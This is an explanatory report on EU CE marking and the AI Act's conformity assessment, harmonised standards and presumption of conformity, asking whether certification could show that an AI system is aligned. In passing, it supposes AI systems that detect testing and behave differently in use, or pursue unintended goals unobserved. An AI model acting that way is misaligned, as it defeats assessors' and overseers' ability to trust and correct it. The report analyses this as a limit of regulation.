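# EU AI Act conformity assessment and harmonised standards as a route to certifying AI alignment

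## What does a CE mark mean?

The CE mark is the pair of letters that manufacturers put on toys, phone chargers, power tools and pacemakers before selling them in the European Union. The mark is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets the EU rules that require it. The manufacturer must first complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements that apply to it. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which extends this procedure to some artificial intelligence systems, such as software that sorts job applications. How useful a CE mark on such software could be depends on how CE marking works for ordinary goods, and most of that goes back to a trade problem of the 1970s and 1980s.

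### One market, many rulebooks

Each member state used to have its own technical rules, so a product that was legal in one country could be illegal in another. The remedy was a single European law for each kind of product, a method that *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's official handbook, calls the "Old Approach". National officials often doubted that companies would protect public health and safety, so they wrote every technical detail into the law. For some goods, such as measuring instruments, public authorities even issued the certificates. Until 1986, every member state had to agree to each law. Paul Channon, then a British trade minister, told Parliament in March 1985 that technical harmonisation had proved "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

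In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, for containing less alcohol than German law demanded. The European Commission took this to mean that a state could refuse another state's goods only if its own authorities showed that the goods failed "essential requirements". If inessential national rules could no longer block trade, European laws did not need to include them. But the ruling gave officials no particular reason to trust foreign goods they had never examined, and much of the later system exists to give them one.

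On 7 May 1985, ministers adopted the "New Approach", set out in the Council of the European Communities' *A new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985). Laws would contain only essential requirements, which are the general results a product must achieve, above all in safety. Standards organisations, chiefly the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, would work out the technical detail in voluntary standards. National authorities would have to presume that a product made to those standards met the essential requirements. This is called the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer could use a different design, but then had to prove that it met the requirements.

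As a general rule, the ministers also barred member states from setting up controls that a product must pass before it goes on sale. Authorities would protect the public with spot checks on the market, and could withdraw a dangerous product even if its papers were in order.

Requirements and standards alone did not create enough trust, so in 1989 and 1990 the Council added common procedures for assessing products. The European Commission counts about 27 directives that use New Approach elements and about 700 traditional ones for industrial products, but each of the 27 covers a much wider range of goods. In 2008 the European Parliament and the Council brought the pieces together in the New Legislative Framework, whose main parts are Regulation 765/2008 and Decision 768/2008. The regulation is directly binding and sets the general meaning of the CE mark and the rules for accrediting assessors.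 The decision is a template of definitions, duties and assessment procedures. It does not bind companies, but the EU institutions have committed to copying it into each new product law as far as they can. The rules on market checks are now in a separate 2019 regulation.

### Who does the checking

Under a law of this kind, the legislator sets the essential requirements. The Commission asks the standards bodies for harmonised standards, which supply the technical detail and take legal effect once the EU's Official Journal cites them. The manufacturer designs the product and assesses it, either alone or with a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale.

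Developing the standards is the slow part. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would cut the average time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

How much outside checking a product gets depends on its "module". Decision 768/2008 sets out eight basic modules, lettered A to H, and each product law offers manufacturers a selection of them. The legislator is supposed to pick lighter modules for simple or low-risk products and heavier ones for products with more severe risks or more complex technology.

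| Module | What the manufacturer does | What the notified body does |
|---|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Documents the design, controls production, declares conformity | Nothing, in the basic version |
| B: type examination | Submits the design file and usually a specimen | Examines them and certifies the type |
| C: conformity to type | Keeps production in line with the certified type | Nothing, in the basic version |
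| D: production quality assurance | Runs a quality system for production and final testing | Approves and audits that system |
| E: product quality assurance | Runs a quality system for final inspection and testing | Approves and audits that system |
| F: product verification | Keeps production in line with the certified type | Tests every item or a statistical sample |
| G: unit verification | Submits one individual product | Examines and tests that product |
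| H: full quality assurance | Runs a quality system from design to final testing | Approves and audits that system |

Module B covers only the design, so it always comes with module C, D, E or F to cover production. Module H1 adds a design examination to module H. Module A is self-assessment, and its counterpart in the AI Act is called "internal control".

Even under the stricter procedures, a notified body does not necessarily test the product the customer buys. Under module H, it mainly audits the manufacturer's procedures for designing and testing products. The European Commission reasons that individual certificates are not necessarily an effective way to deal with mass-produced goods, which makes sense for a factory that makes a million identical valves. But this means "third-party assessment" can describe anything from a laboratory test to a review of how a company organises its work.

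The competence and independence of notified bodies also need checking, because many are private firms and the manufacturer chooses and pays its own assessor. This is usually done through accreditation. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which examines would-be assessors against international standards for testing and certification work. It may not run as a commercial business or compete with the bodies it examines, and its counterparts in other countries evaluate it. A national authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states of the approved assessor (hence "notified body"), and the Commission lists it in a public database called NANDO. The Commission describes the whole arrangement as a "quality chain", in which one weak link puts the rest in doubt.

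### From drawing to mark: a wooden car

Suppose a small firm wants to sell a wooden toy car for two-year-olds. The first of six steps in the European Commission's instructions to manufacturers is to work out which laws apply. For a plain wooden car, the main one is the 2009 toy safety directive, which a 2025 regulation is replacing. More laws would apply if the car had a motor or radio control.

The second step is to find the requirements that matter for this product. One is that toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, must be too large to swallow or inhale. This essential requirement specifies a result but no method. The method comes from a harmonised standard, EN 71-1. A tester drops the car, twists its wheels and pulls at them with a set force. Anything that comes loose goes into a small metal cylinder, roughly the size of a young child's throat, and the car fails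 if the piece fits entirely inside.

Next the firm must check whether it needs a notified body. Under the toy directive it can use module A if harmonised standards cover all the relevant hazards and it has followed them. If the car had a feature that no standard covers, the firm would have to send a specimen to a notified body for type examination. This car has no such feature, so the firm may use module A and do the assessment itself.

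The firm runs the tests, or pays a laboratory to run them, and compiles a technical file with the drawings, the list of materials and paints, an analysis of the hazards and the test results. Then an officer of the firm signs the declaration of conformity, a short document. NIST, the American standards agency, lists its contents for exporters: the product, the manufacturer's name and address, the laws and standards applied, any notified body, a date, a signature, and a statement that the manufacturer alone is responsible. The firm has to keep the file and the declaration for ten years, or for whatever period the relevant law sets. Finally, it prints the letters CE on the car, at least five millimetres high.

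The car can now be sold anywhere in the EU, though no public official has looked at it. A surveillance authority can later take a car from a shop, repeat the cylinder test, ask for the file, and order the cars off the shelves if a wheel comes loose and fits in the cylinder. Under the 1985 scheme, the authority also had to work out whether the product failed to meet the requirements, the firm had misapplied the standard, or the standard itself was defective.

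Such checks are rare. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that 102 products were checked per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023.

### The manufacturer's own word

The CE mark is a manufacturer's statement that its product meets the EU rules that provide for the mark. The European Union Agency for Railways' *CE marking*, copying the definition from Decision 768/2008, describes it as a marking "by which the manufacturer indicates that the product is in conformity" with those rules. Many shoppers think it shows approval by a European authority, but no such authority exists for most products. The mark doesn't always mean that the product was tested, either. Danish Standards, Denmark's standards organisation, warns that the law requires no test for some products. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind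 CE marking* (2017) found the system "not watertight" and concluded that buyers cannot assume a product is safe because it has the mark.

A CE mark by itself is evidence that a company has claimed conformity. The manufacturer is answerable for a false declaration, and for riskier goods a notified body has also been involved in the assessment. If that body took part in checking production, its identification number follows the letters "CE", so an attentive buyer can sometimes tell these goods from those the manufacturer assessed alone. How strongly the mark supports actual conformity depends on the assessment module, the standard and how likely a later check is.

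The law also forbids companies from putting the CE mark on products for which no EU rule requires it, according to *CE marking*, a guide on the German government's Bundesportal website. This matters for AI because the AI Act provides for CE marking in only one of its parts.

### The AI Act, and what "aligned" means

The European Commission's *New legislative framework* page lists thirty laws that follow the 2008 template or align with it, including the AI Act and laws on toys, lifts and fertilisers. The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk because of their intended purpose or their role in a regulated product. The Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives examples that include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people for loans. Providers, the people or organisations that develop such systems and supply them under their own name, will have to meet essential requirements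 and carry out a conformity assessment before sale. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* summarises the requirements, which concern risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, has postponed these duties.

A separate part of the Act deals with general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. Everyday speech uses "AI" for both models and systems, so the difference is easy to miss. A model is the trained component of a system. In a chatbot, it is the very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that a computer uses to turn a text into a reply. A system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, instructions, filters and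 perhaps connections to other software.

If a recruitment company builds a CV-sorting program on a model licensed from a large AI developer, the program is the high-risk AI system, and the recruitment company must take it through conformity assessment. The model's developer has other duties, which don't lead to a CE mark or a certificate. The Commission's request for standards likewise left out the duties for general-purpose models, although the Joint Research Centre expects the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain such a model.

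Nothing so far concerns alignment as such. Researchers use the word in several senses. Here, an AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users legitimately intend, including when nobody is observing it and in situations that are new to it. "Legitimately" excludes intentions such as a user's wish for help with fraud. Alignment is different from accuracy: an aligned system can still misread a CV, and a highly capable system can make very few errors while pursuing something its developers did not intend.

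The clause about unobserved and new situations is the hardest for a certifier to deal with. A wheel that withstands a given pull in the laboratory will withstand the same pull in a nursery. But an AI system may behave well in a test because the test resembles its training, or because the system detects that it is being tested, and then behave differently in use.

It is unclear whether conformity with a standard, assessed in this way, could ever amount to a finding that an AI system is aligned. The European Commission holds that the New Approach suits only fields where the law can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, where the products are similar enough to share requirements, and where standards can address the hazards. The Council of the European Communities wanted each requirement worded precisely enough for an assessor to certify a product against it even without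 a standard. Choking hazards meet these conditions easily. A legislator can demand that no loose part be small enough to swallow, and an engineer can test for that with a metal cylinder. For alignment, somebody would have to write the requirement and then find an equivalent test, and it is not obvious that either can be done.

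## Which AI systems are assessed, against what, and by whom?

Only high-risk AI systems need a conformity assessment under the AI Act, so a provider first has to work out whether its system is high-risk. Under Article 6, a system can qualify through its connection to a regulated product or through a sensitive use.

### Products and uses

The product route builds on existing EU safety laws, listed in Annex I of the Act. The current wording, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* page, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment for health or safety reasons. Software that checks a lift's doors for trapped passengers could qualify, but software that picks the lift's music would not, because it is not a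 safety component.

The second condition ties the AI rules to decisions legislators made years earlier about products such as lifts or pacemakers. If a product's own law lets every manufacturer assess it without an outside body, an AI component doesn't make it high-risk by this route.

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus narrowed the product route. Systems that serve only convenience, performance or non-safety quality control no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger someone. The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where very little of the AI Act applies directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. Section A still lists eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices.

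The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. These uses often raise concerns about people's rights more than their physical safety.

A provider can escape Annex III through an exemption in Article 6(3), if its system poses no significant risk of harm. The system must fit one of four descriptions:

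- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make, for instance by translating the file.

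A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or reliability. Most software that ranks job applicants does this, so it does not qualify.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to national authorities on request. The Omnibus cut several items from the registration form, including the summary of the provider's grounds, so the public can now see which of the four descriptions a provider relies on but not its reasons for doing so.

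### The provider's stated purpose

Both routes depend on the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* tells providers to establish the intended purpose before they classify a system. A chat assistant sold as a writing aid is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the provider advertises it to personnel departments as a way to rank candidates.

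This gives providers a lot of control over how their systems are classified, within limits. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not outweigh marketing that invites a high-risk use, and a provider cannot split one hiring decision among several small models and classify each separately. If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the assessment. The original developer must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be made high-risk.

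A system's risk class depends on its intended use, regardless of how capable or autonomous it is. A small model that scores loan applicants is therefore high-risk, while an agent that writes software for days without supervision is not, unless its provider intends it for an Annex III use or a safety function. This matters for alignment because the agent has far more opportunity to pursue something its developers did not intend.

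### Why the rules do not apply yet

Providers were supposed to meet the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 and the product rules from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027 and the product rules to 2 August 2028.

The legislators' explanation was that standards, common specifications and other guidance were not ready, and that member states had been slow to set up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Complying would therefore have cost more than expected. The Commission's guidelines on Article 6 were due by 2 February 2026, but in May it was still consulting on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

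If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. An applicant-ranking program launched in November 2027 and left unchanged could in principle stay on the market indefinitely without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and deployers (the organisations that use them) must comply by 2 August 2030. Few companies leave AI software unchanged for long, so the loophole may matter less than it would for physical products such as lifts, but it gives providers a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

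### What the provider must show

The essential requirements are in Articles 8 to 15. Article 8 requires systems to meet the others, taking into account their intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 17 adds a duty that concerns the company.

| Article | What the provider must show |
|---|---|
| 9: risk management | A continuing process for finding, estimating and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including tests before sale |
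| 10: data | Relevant and sufficiently representative data for training, validation and testing, as complete and free of errors as possible, with checks for bias |
| 11: technical documentation | An up-to-date file, ready before sale, that demonstrates compliance |
| 12: record-keeping | Automatic logs of relevant events throughout the system's life |
| 13: transparency | Instructions that let deployers interpret the output and know the system's limits |
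| 14: human oversight | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | An "appropriate" level of each, kept up over the system's life |
| 17: quality management | Written policies and procedures for thirteen aspects of the company's work |

Most of these entries describe a process or a document. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns them into a checklist with questions such as "Is there a risk management system in place?" and "Has technical documentation been drawn up?" An assessor can answer such questions with confidence but learns little from the answers about how the system behaves.

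The data requirement goes further, because an assessor can compare a data set with the people the system will be used on. The law firm CMS's *EU AI Act Questions and Answers* notes that data quality depends on the intended purpose. For example, a tool for hiring nurses in Finland needs data that represent Finnish nurses, and American office workers' CVs would be unsuitable, however many there were. The Omnibus lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where they strictly need it to find and correct bias.

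The quality management duty covers matters such as design control, testing procedures, data handling, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. Smaller companies can meet parts of it in a simplified way. A separate standard, EN 18286, deals with this duty.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and estimate them for both proper use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment.

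In practice, the provider judges whether a system's risk is acceptable. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also tests products, the provider assesses the overall residual risk and may not put the system on the market if that risk is unacceptable. If a notified body takes part, it can challenge the provider's reasoning. Otherwise, the first outsider to examine that reasoning may be a market surveillance authority, after people have started using the system.

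The law does not specify an acceptable rate of wrongly rejected job applicants. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes judging what is acceptable by proportionality and the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, long used in British safety law, a company must, roughly, keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This would at least give a court a starting point, but it works only where someone can estimate the risk.

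Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. This stops them from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, but they still choose it themselves. The article's risk management duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. On a literal reading, a risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce could fall outside it.

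Misalignment could count as a foreseeable risk. In the Omnibus, EU legislators named "unpredictable model behaviour" among the dangers that the high-risk requirements address. A provider with evidence that its system behaves differently when unobserved would have to address this under Article 9, while one that never looked for such evidence would have less to document.

### Human oversight

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice anomalies, to interpret its output correctly, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something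 similar.

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For a hiring tool, one measure might be an instruction that a trained recruiter review every rejection. An assessor can easily confirm that such an instruction or a stop button exists. To learn whether the oversight works, somebody would have to plant wrong outputs and count how many the recruiters catch. Article 14 does not prescribe such a trial, although the word "effectively" gives an assessor a reason to ask for one.

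Oversight protects people from a misaligned system only if the misbehaviour is visible. A recruiter can overrule a ranking that looks absurd, but will probably accept a plausible one that the system produced for the wrong reasons.

### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds either. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, which lets buyers compare two systems if both providers measured the same thing.

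Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resilience to outsiders who try to manipulate the system, for example by corrupting its training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both sets of provisions.

Resistance to faults and attacks does not quite capture alignment, because a system can have both and still reliably pursue the wrong goal. The Act's closest wording is its requirement that systems "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. A system that behaved well only in tests would fail that requirement.

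### Who carries out the assessment?

Article 43 assigns each high-risk system to a procedure. With the 2026 amendments, a provider can work through it as follows:

1. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I cover the system? If so, the provider follows that law's procedure, which now includes the AI requirements. This applies even if the system also has an Annex III use.
2. If no such law applies, is the system biometric? If not, the provider uses internal control.
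3. If it is biometric, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue as a substitute? If so, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If not, it needs a notified body. Where the EU has published a standard with a restriction, it needs one only for the restricted part.
4. Who will use the biometric system? Normally the provider can pick any notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

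Providers of AI systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III use internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the text, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation against the requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

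A notified body assesses the same two things, the provider's quality system and documentation. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, it also keeps the quality system under continuing surveillance. It can get access to the training and test data, demand more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. These powers are the most useful in the procedure for alignment, because an assessor could use them to look for behaviour that the provider's tests missed. But the assessor would still be checking the system against the requirements of Articles 8 to 15.

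Every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body while no harmonised standard exists. Once standards are available, a provider that follows them can do without one, so progress on standards may reduce outside scrutiny. But the Commission can also extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

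Manufacturers of regulated products keep the choices their sector's law gives them. If that law lets them avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, they can still do so only if they have also followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

### The supply of notified bodies

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. The Omnibus gives no number, but it cites the late arrival of the conformity assessment framework as a reason for delay, and much of it is meant to speed up designation. For example, an organisation that already assesses medical devices can make a single application and go through one combined examination, where the sector's law provides for this.

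Existing bodies under the Section A laws can also assess AI systems in the meantime if an authority has already checked their independence and relevant competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new list of codes specifies which kinds of AI each body may assess. The codes, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, include one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as agents. A body competent to examine a system for reading X-rays will not automatically be competent to examine an agent.

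### What the AI Office assesses

The Omnibus also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for third-party assessments of certain high-risk systems before they are sold (new Article 75(1e)). These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, plus those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. This appears to give a public authority a way to certify the products of the leading AI developers.

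Third-party assessment reaches very few of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It applies only to regulated products and biometric systems. For systems built on a company's own model, the AI Office's remit excludes regulated products, so only biometric systems remain. Providers of those systems can use internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards. That leaves cases such as an emotion-recognition tool that a model developer builds on its own model without following all the standards. The platform category could add a few more, perhaps including a regulated product inside a platform. A general chatbot is not high-risk, and a developer's own hiring tool would go through internal control, although the AI Office would supervise it afterwards.

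The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, so the AI Office will not do it itself. The provider pays the body directly, but the Commission assigns the work and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. In ordinary CE marking the manufacturer picks its own assessor, so having the Commission assign the work removes one source of pressure on assessors to be lenient.

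### After the assessment

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, which can be digital for software. Providers must also register most Annex III systems in the EU database. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and entries for law enforcement and migration go into a non-public section of the EU database.

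According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a notified body's certificate lasts up to five years for Annex I systems and up to four for Annex III systems, and the body can extend it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. The provider can appeal. Systems assessed through internal control don't receive a certificate.

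Under either procedure, a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count, even if the system keeps learning in use. The rule is harder to apply when a system depends on someone else's model, because if the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the system's behaviour may change in ways that its provider neither planned nor noticed.

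### Three examples

Suppose a recruitment company builds a program that ranks job applicants. Employment is an Annex III area, and ranking people by their likely performance is profiling, so the exemption does not apply. The company uses internal control. It identifies the risk that the program will undervalue women, and decides in advance that the shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women may differ by at most five percentage points. It measures accuracy by how often the program agrees with recruiters' past choices. The company tests the program, writes instructions for recruiters, signs the declaration and registers the program. Nobody outside the company has to agree that the five-point limit is acceptable or that the accuracy measure is a good one.

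A second company sells cameras that compare the faces of stadium visitors with a list of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, so the company needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards. Unlocking a phone with your face is different, because the phone only confirms that you are who you claim to be. If the system wrongly matches two faces once in a million comparisons, then with 50,000 visitors and 200 names on the list, it makes ten million comparisons and produces about ten false matches per game. Whether that is "appropriate" depends largely on how the stadium handles a match. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the stadium acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

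The third product is software that marks suspicious spots on lung scans. Medical-device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs a diagnosis, so the product is high-risk by the product route, and the AI rules apply to it from 2 August 2028. The notified body checks it against the medical and AI requirements in a single procedure. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where sector laws already give equivalent protection, which could remove some of the AI duties.

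According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the interim power of existing notified bodies lasts eighteen months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules start. But the operative text only sets a deadline for those bodies to apply for designation. If authorities process the applications slowly, it is unclear who could assess this manufacturer's lung software in August 2028.

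## What does following a harmonised standard prove in law?

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to show it. Following the standard does not prove that the system is safe, or even legal. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers, and it starts only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission may do so months after the drafters finish the standard, or not at all.

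### From request to citation

The basic rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012). Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The Commission asks the standards organisations for a standard, and specifies which legal requirements it should cover and by when. Representatives of the member states have to approve the request. The organisations usually accept, even when they doubt that they can meet the deadline.
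2. Experts from the national standards bodies draft the text in a technical committee. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and confidentiality rules stop them from revealing working drafts. A draft moves on once the experts agree unanimously or at least reach a consensus.
3. In the public enquiry, the national bodies collect comments on the complete draft from interested groups in their countries and cast a first vote. The drafters then revise the text.
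4. The national bodies vote on the final draft. A "no" can send it back for another round.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for a fee.
6. The Commission assesses whether the standard matches its request and the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

Under a 2022 amendment to the regulation, only delegates of the national bodies may accept a request or adopt the resulting standard, so companies can send experts to help draft it but cannot vote.

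Drafters may leave out a passage that proves very controversial, according to Pouget and colleagues. The standard then covers less than the Commission asked for. An alignment test would be an obvious candidate for removal, because experts agree so little on what one should look like.

The European Commission checks standards for the AI Act itself, though in some other fields it hires consultants to do this. It says its officials also attend the drafters' meetings as observers.

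A finished standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission cites it. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/2631* (2024), which cited a standard on the sterile processing of medical products, specified that the presumption of conformity would run from the day of publication. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, but it did not take legal effect until 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A provider that fully followed the standard in August therefore had some evidence of careful work but no presumption of conformity.

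### The wording of Article 40

Article 40(1) of the AI Act creates the presumption in one long sentence, which the table splits into parts. The table uses the amended text in the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*.

| Words in Article 40(1) | Effect |
|---|---|
| "High-risk AI systems or general-purpose AI models" | The benefit belongs to a particular system or model. The provider's other products and its reputation don't count. For models, a code of practice currently takes the place of standards. |
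| "in conformity with harmonised standards or parts thereof" | The system must actually conform. A provider that follows part of a standard gets a presumption for that part. |
| "the references of which have been published in the Official Journal" | An uncited standard gives no presumption, however good it is. |
| "shall be presumed to be in conformity" | Authorities start from the assumption that the system complies, but they can disprove it. |
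| "the requirements set out in Section 2 of this Chapter" | For high-risk systems, the presumption reaches Articles 8 to 15. |
| "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" | The provider must demonstrate compliance in some other way wherever the standard is silent. |

The citation requirement rules out some well-known certificates, including those for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Many companies advertise compliance with it, but the European Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, and has asked for a new European standard instead.

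A provider can use an annex that matches a cited standard's clauses to the Act's requirements to check which requirements the standard covers. This works well if a clause either addresses a requirement or doesn't. The meaning of "cover" is less clear when a standard mentions a requirement but gives very little guidance on how to meet it.

The limit to Section 2 also makes it unclear whether EN 18286 can give a presumption of conformity. The standard deals only with the duty to have a quality management system. That duty is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3, so on a literal reading no standard can give a presumption for it. The European Commission's 2025 request for standards likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, yet the Commission has cited EN 18286. In the Omnibus, legislators added a paragraph to Article 40 that refers to a presumption of conformity with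 Sections 2 and 3, but they left the first paragraph unchanged. They probably meant the presumption to cover both sections, though a court could disagree.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), high-risk AI systems that conform to cited AI Act standards also get a presumption of conformity under the machinery regulation. A standard that omits a hazard could therefore weaken the checks under both laws.

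### Who has to prove what

Standards are voluntary under the European Union's 2012 standardisation regulation, which defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A provider can ignore every AI standard and still lawfully affix the CE mark, but it then has to work out itself what the Act requires. It must describe in detail in its technical documentation the solutions it chose to meet the requirements. It can rely on handbooks, legal advice or foreign standards, but none of these gives it a presumption of conformity. If an authority asks why its accuracy level is "appropriate", the provider has to justify it in full.

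A provider that uses a cited standard only has to show that it followed the standard. The European Commission says the presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which must disprove it.

Suppose the recruitment company from the earlier example follows an imaginary standard on bias, which requires providers to compare a program's error rates for men and women on at least 5,000 job applications. If a market surveillance authority suspects that the company's program treats people unfairly, it can challenge the presumption of conformity in several ways.

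The easiest way for the authority to challenge the presumption of conformity is to show that the company did not follow the standard. If the company tested only 3,000 applications when the standard required more, the presumption never arose. The authority might also find a problem that the standard does not cover. If the program marks down applicants over fifty and the standard deals only with sex discrimination, the company has to defend its treatment of age without relying on the standard.

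The hard case is a company that followed the standard on the point in dispute. For example, the program's average error rates for men and women may be equal, but the authority's tests show that it consistently underrates women who have taken parental leave. The authority must then prove that the program breaches the Act even though it conforms to the standard, which implies that the standard is defective. If the company does not fix the program, the authority can restrict it or take it off the market. Under Article 79, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states whether it attributes the breach to a shortcoming in the standard. If another state or the Commission objects to the measure, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. If it decides that the measure is justified and that the standard is at fault, it must reconsider the standard's citation.

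The presumption is more useful to a provider when the legal requirement is less precise. An authority can easily prove that a toy wheel is small enough to swallow, even if the toy complies with a standard. It is much harder to prove that an accuracy level is not "appropriate" when the provider arrived at it by a method the Commission has approved. Since the AI Act's requirements contain many words like "appropriate", the presumption may be stronger in practice for AI than for toys.

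### When a standard is late or defective

A member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection if it thinks a standard does not fully meet the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults experts and decides whether to cite the standard, refuse to cite it, or cite it with a restriction. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. It publishes these decisions on its *Notification system* web page. Companies, charities and researchers can't file objections, so a scientist who found that an AI standard missed a dangerous behaviour would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

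A restriction removes the presumption of conformity from part of a standard. In January 2025 the Commission cited three cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment with restrictions. Under one of them, a product that lets its user go without a password gets no presumption on that point. The drafters had allowed this option, but the Commission thought it unsafe. A restriction on an AI standard could likewise exclude, for instance, a testing method that the Commission considered too weak.

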